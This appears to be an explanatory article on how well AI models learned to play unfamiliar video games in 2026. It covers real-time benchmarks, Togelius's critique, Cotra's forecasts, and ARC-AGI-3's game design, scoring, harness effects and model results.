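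The harness may be the more important part of that result. In January 2026, Kenny had expected a win to depend on a carefully hand-built harness, and spent time trying to make one. Astra built the winning harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The bet limits tailoring partly by counting the time people spend on it, and a model that can connect itself to each new game takes almost none of their time. Judges would still have to decide whether the time the model spends building its harness counts as time spent learning the game.

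### Games that do not wait

Pausing worked for Portal, but it would not work for online games, and it removes much of the challenge from action games. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models without pausing, on 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks in which the situation keeps changing, such as steering a snake to eat five apples or winning a live auction. On the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

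At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70.0% of the game and web tasks combined when the clock stopped while they thought. When the clock kept running, Claude Opus 5 completed 14.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 24.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance dropped similarly in the tests that compared it with Gamer.

Faster servers would solve only part of this. In another version of the test, Tang and colleagues ignored the real delay and counted one second for every 64 tokens, or fragments of text, that a model generated. Opus 5 then completed 30.0% of the tasks and Gemini 34.0%, less than half of what they managed with pauses, because they wrote too much before acting. Thinking less would not fully solve the problem either, since one fast model responded in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts.

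Snake is an old game, so these figures measure timing rather than learning. They suggest that a general model would fail at many shooters and racing games even if it understood them perfectly. How much that hurts Brundage's side depends on whether the judges let the AI pause the game and how many fast games they include in "almost any".

### Togelius's case against general game AI

Julian Togelius, the NYU professor who had welcomed DeepMind's SIMA 2, is also the best-known critic of claims that AI can play games generally. In *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, Smith quotes him as saying, "We do not have general game AI." He was harsher about how language models did on a long-running game benchmark that he had updated for them, saying, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them", according to NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video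 Games?* One such benchmark, *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), covers 118 simple games, and an early small model failed most of the levels.

Togelius and his co-authors make the full argument in a position paper, which NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises. Games vary enormously, and together they test spatial reasoning, long-term planning, social intuition and learning by trial and error. Each existing method covers only part of that range. Reinforcement learning produces agents that can fail when a game's colours or positions change. Planning programs like those used for chess need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most video games don't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text but few sequences of game states and actions, and their best-known successes depend on harnesses made for a particular game.

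The paper proposes a test in which an AI would have to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person needs. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the authors as saying that researchers are "nowhere near solving" this. They also wrote that when a language model plays a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure".

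That last claim is out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzle games. The point about harnesses is also much weaker now that models finish FireRed from screenshots and Astra has built its own harness for NetHack. Results on Portal weaken the argument about spatial reasoning, though Hu's runs show how easily Fable 5 got lost only a few months ago.

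The argument from variety has held up better. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 games based on the Steam and App Store charts, which is close to the proposed test. In February, the best models scored under 10% of the human average on most of the games. The models discussed here from May 2026 onwards are newer, so that figure probably understates what AI can do now. But the successes since then come mostly from individual games that a company or an enthusiast chose to publicise, not from a broad sample.

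Togelius's test is also harder than the bet in one respect. The AI must win each game, with perhaps tens of hours to do so according to NYU's summary, while the bet requires it only to learn the basics and solve some puzzles.

### Faster than forecast

Writing on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a generic harness. She gave a 20% chance that it would match a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2 without having read guides to the game.

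In her August post *Hurtling through 2026*, she scored the first forecast as met and the second as not yet met. She judged progress in game play to be a bit ahead of her expectations.

Her verdict on Pokémon depends partly on an unusual measure of speed. She compares the amount of computing used instead of the hours taken, which she argues is fairer. By her rough estimate, a child's brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, while a frontier model uses about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> for each token. A model would therefore have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computing as the child. By this measure, Fable 5 learned more efficiently than the child, even though it took longer. But the bet's limits are in minutes and hours, so this argument would not help a model that was too slow.

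The forecast that came true was also easier to meet from memory, because it allowed games whose guides were in the model's training data. The Slay the Spire 2 forecast excluded such games, but it required the skill of a top player, far beyond the basics. Cotra scored both forecasts on 13 August, three weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out.

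## Can AI work out the rules of games made to be new to it?

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 from original puzzle games without instructions and keeps most of them secret, so models cannot rely on published guides as they can in Pokémon. In March 2026, all leading models scored below 1% on the test. By November one had scored 100%, but only with the more generous of two harnesses. The games are also much simpler than most commercial games.

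### The games

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses these to test commercial models through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are for a competition in which entrants submit their code. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help only a little.

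Every game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo, and can click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and colours don't have their conventional meanings, such as green for "go". The designers assumed only basic intuitions, for example that objects persist and bump into each other, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. To check that two of their own games were different, they tested whether a program less than half as long as two separate solutions combined could solve both.

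Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, well within the bet's "minutes or hours". ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that some people can finish each one, but a typical person would not finish them all.

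### One game from the player's side

The public game ar25 opens on a few coloured shapes and a line, with no hint of what to do. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of what is evidently the same game. When the player moves a black piece, its reflection on the other side of the line moves with it. A player can notice this after a few key presses. The goal is harder to work out, because nothing explains the yellow squares. The player has to guess that they are targets and test the guess by covering them all, which ends the level.

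Later levels add to the rules. In the second, the player can move the mirror line, and the third has a movable horizontal line and a choice of pieces. Someone who cleared the first level by trial and error, without understanding the reflection, will be stuck on these. Such levels are close to what the bet means by original puzzles in a game's own world, and the hidden games have no published solutions.

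ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from the spring of 2026 went wrong in working out a game's rules. Claude Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by its fourth step and cleared the first level, but it didn't discover that the line could move until step 227, and then it invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also recognized the mirroring but kept returning to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

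### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a player needs with a human baseline. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the first-time players who completed it. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of moves the AI took, the score for a completed level is:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* ÷ *a*)²

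The score for a finished level is the baseline number of moves divided by the number the AI took, squared, up to a limit of 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 30 moves, an AI that takes 40 gets (30 ÷ 40)², or 56%. If it takes 60 it gets 25%, and if it takes 300 it gets 1%. If it takes 25, the formula gives 144%, which the limit cuts to 115%. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level.) Thinking, using tools and writing notes do not count as moves.

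Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so doing very well on the early levels doesn't make up for failing the last ones. The final score is the average over all games.

A player who solved everything can therefore score well below 100%. In a game with six levels, a player who finishes all six but needs 44% more moves than the baseline on each scores about 48%. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth gets about the same score. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model could score far below 100% and still do as well as an ordinary adult, which is the standard the bet implies.

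### The scores up to July

At the launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both used the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves.

Even the few levels these models cleared were poor evidence of learning. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. That level happened to be solvable despite the mistake, but the next one required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. A judge who took completing a tutorial as proof of "the basics" would have been misled.

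Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the same harness and completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Why memory changes the scores so much

OpenAI suspected that the harness was holding its model back. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen written out as text takes about 4,000 characters, so the history had room for about 40 screens. The human baseline for the public games averages almost 700 moves per game.

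OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% was for the hidden games, which are harder, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which was also for the hidden games. Han and colleagues calculate from ARC Prize's records that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

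Han and colleagues also added parts to a harness one at a time and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games after each addition. Showing the model pictures instead of rows of numbers raised its score from 13.3% to 47.3%, and more time and moves raised it to 51.7%. A continuous conversation with summaries brought the score to 65.8%, and two files of notes brought it to 70.1%. Storing every past screen and letting the model look back at any of them raised the score to 94.1%. Letting the model read exact pixel colours raised it to 99.0%.

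The pictures probably helped partly by saving memory, since each used about 300 tokens, compared with 4,000 for the same screen as text. When the researchers put text back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as before. By July the model could apparently already work out most of the rules, provided it could look back at what it had seen. But the public games came out before the model, and Han and colleagues could not rule out that it had trained on them.

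### GPT-6 Astra and after

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a provider adapter, which uses the developer's own interface to preserve reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The later results are also for hidden games.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
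| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The later standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores for Fable 5.2 and Carbon without naming the harness. They appear to be adapter scores, because the page's figures for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Argon match those models' adapter scores. The ability is far from universal. On the same page, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, scored 2.8%, and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%.

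*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain for two months. Constantin also reported that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. ARC Prize's own figure for Astra appears not to have changed, since its results page still listed 99.95% in late November.

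Astra mastered the benchmark about half a year after the launch, which few people at the foundation had expected. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for the project, gave his personal view that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would master it, and that a big lab could not do so with money and computing.

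### Are the memory settings fair?

ARC Prize originally wanted no harness beyond a short prompt telling the model that it was playing a game and should win, because people could build their own understanding of particular games into a harness. This had evidently happened with one that researchers built around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another public game, but in a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, told Push to Talk that he drew the line at the developer's public interface, because anything behind it had to be general enough for paying customers, while anything in front of it might contain human help.

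The two settings are on the permitted side of that line. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, said so in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were "available to all API users". He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but said he could accept this if everyone reported settings and costs clearly.

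There is still a case for the standard harness, because it gives every model the same conditions and lets it write down anything for later use. A model that keeps poor notes has a real weakness. But the results suggest that the scores partly depend on something other than skill at the games or at keeping notes. With its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, twice the 17.5% it got with low reasoning. This may be because, without private reasoning, it put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning.

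Testing with the adapter seems fairer for the bet, because a person learning a game remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter also contains nothing about any particular game, so it hardly counts as tailoring.

Astra's 99.9% run was also cheaper than the best standard run, at about $340 per game compared with about $475. The total for all 55 games was $18,817, a small fraction of the bet's suggested budget. Human testers cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize also found that adapter runs were 3.66 times faster than standard ones, but it gave only the ratio, so it is unclear whether Astra learned a game in minutes or in hours.

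### How Astra played

Astra's notes described each game in compact symbols. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying (nothing), and the direction the player faces. In another, it numbered every movable part and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", along with the coordinates of the buttons that would carry them out. These notes recorded the rules in a form Astra could use for planning, whereas Opus 4.7 identified the effects of individual moves but often failed to work out a rule from them.

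In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this experiment is a weaker comparison between Astra and a person.

With the adapter, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could solve the games.

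Astra can't have memorised the hidden games unless they leaked, but a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests, because a Gemini model used the tests' colour code without being told it. The technical report doesn't say how similar practice games would have to be to the hidden ones to help.

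Leaks are less of a concern in the open competition, because its games never leave the foundation's servers. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score. Tufa had also led at the halfway point in June, with a small open model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, Tufa found at that point that hand-made tools made the model worse. However, entrants prepare for this one kind of game, which the bet's judges would not let a system do.

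### What small, untimed games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules, the part of the bet's task that Pokémon tests worst. It leaves out much of the rest of the task. The games are small and two-dimensional, with fixed rules and a definite end. They advance only when the player acts, so the response delay that ruins models' play in action games does no harm here.

Changing only how a game looks can lower an AI's score. When Han and colleagues redrew the public games in 3D without changing the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's score with their full harness fell from 99.0% to 84.1%. That is still high, but the pictures were simpler than those in a modern commercial game.

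The 100 chart-based games in *AI GameStore* cover a wider range of play, including action, puzzle and board games. Its researchers picked games that were popular and quick to learn. A language model rewrote each as a small browser game, and people played the results and asked for corrections until they worked. The rewritten versions are new software, but participants rated their mechanics as very similar to the originals'. The collection is therefore a better test of whether AI can play many kinds of games than of whether it can work out unfamiliar rules.

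The researchers had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 also played each game for two minutes of game time, with a description of the game and its controls. The harness paused the game every second so the model could choose its next moves, and let it keep notes. On a scale where the human median is 100, the best model averaged 8.5. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

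That average is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down sharply. A model that matched people on half the games and scored the minimum of 1 on the rest would average only 10. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and usually reached 10–30% of the human score in the others. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world worked. They did no better in games that needed little timing, so slow reactions were not the main cause of their low scores.

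By October, Han and colleagues had got GPT-5.6 Sol to score above the human median on the ten public AI GameStore games, using the same harness as for ARC-AGI-3. That is a large rise from the earlier score of 8.5, but it covers only a tenth of the games, and the model may have seen those in training. The human median is also a low standard because it reflects only a person's first two minutes with a game. No results for GPT-6 Astra or later models on the other 90 games appear to be public.
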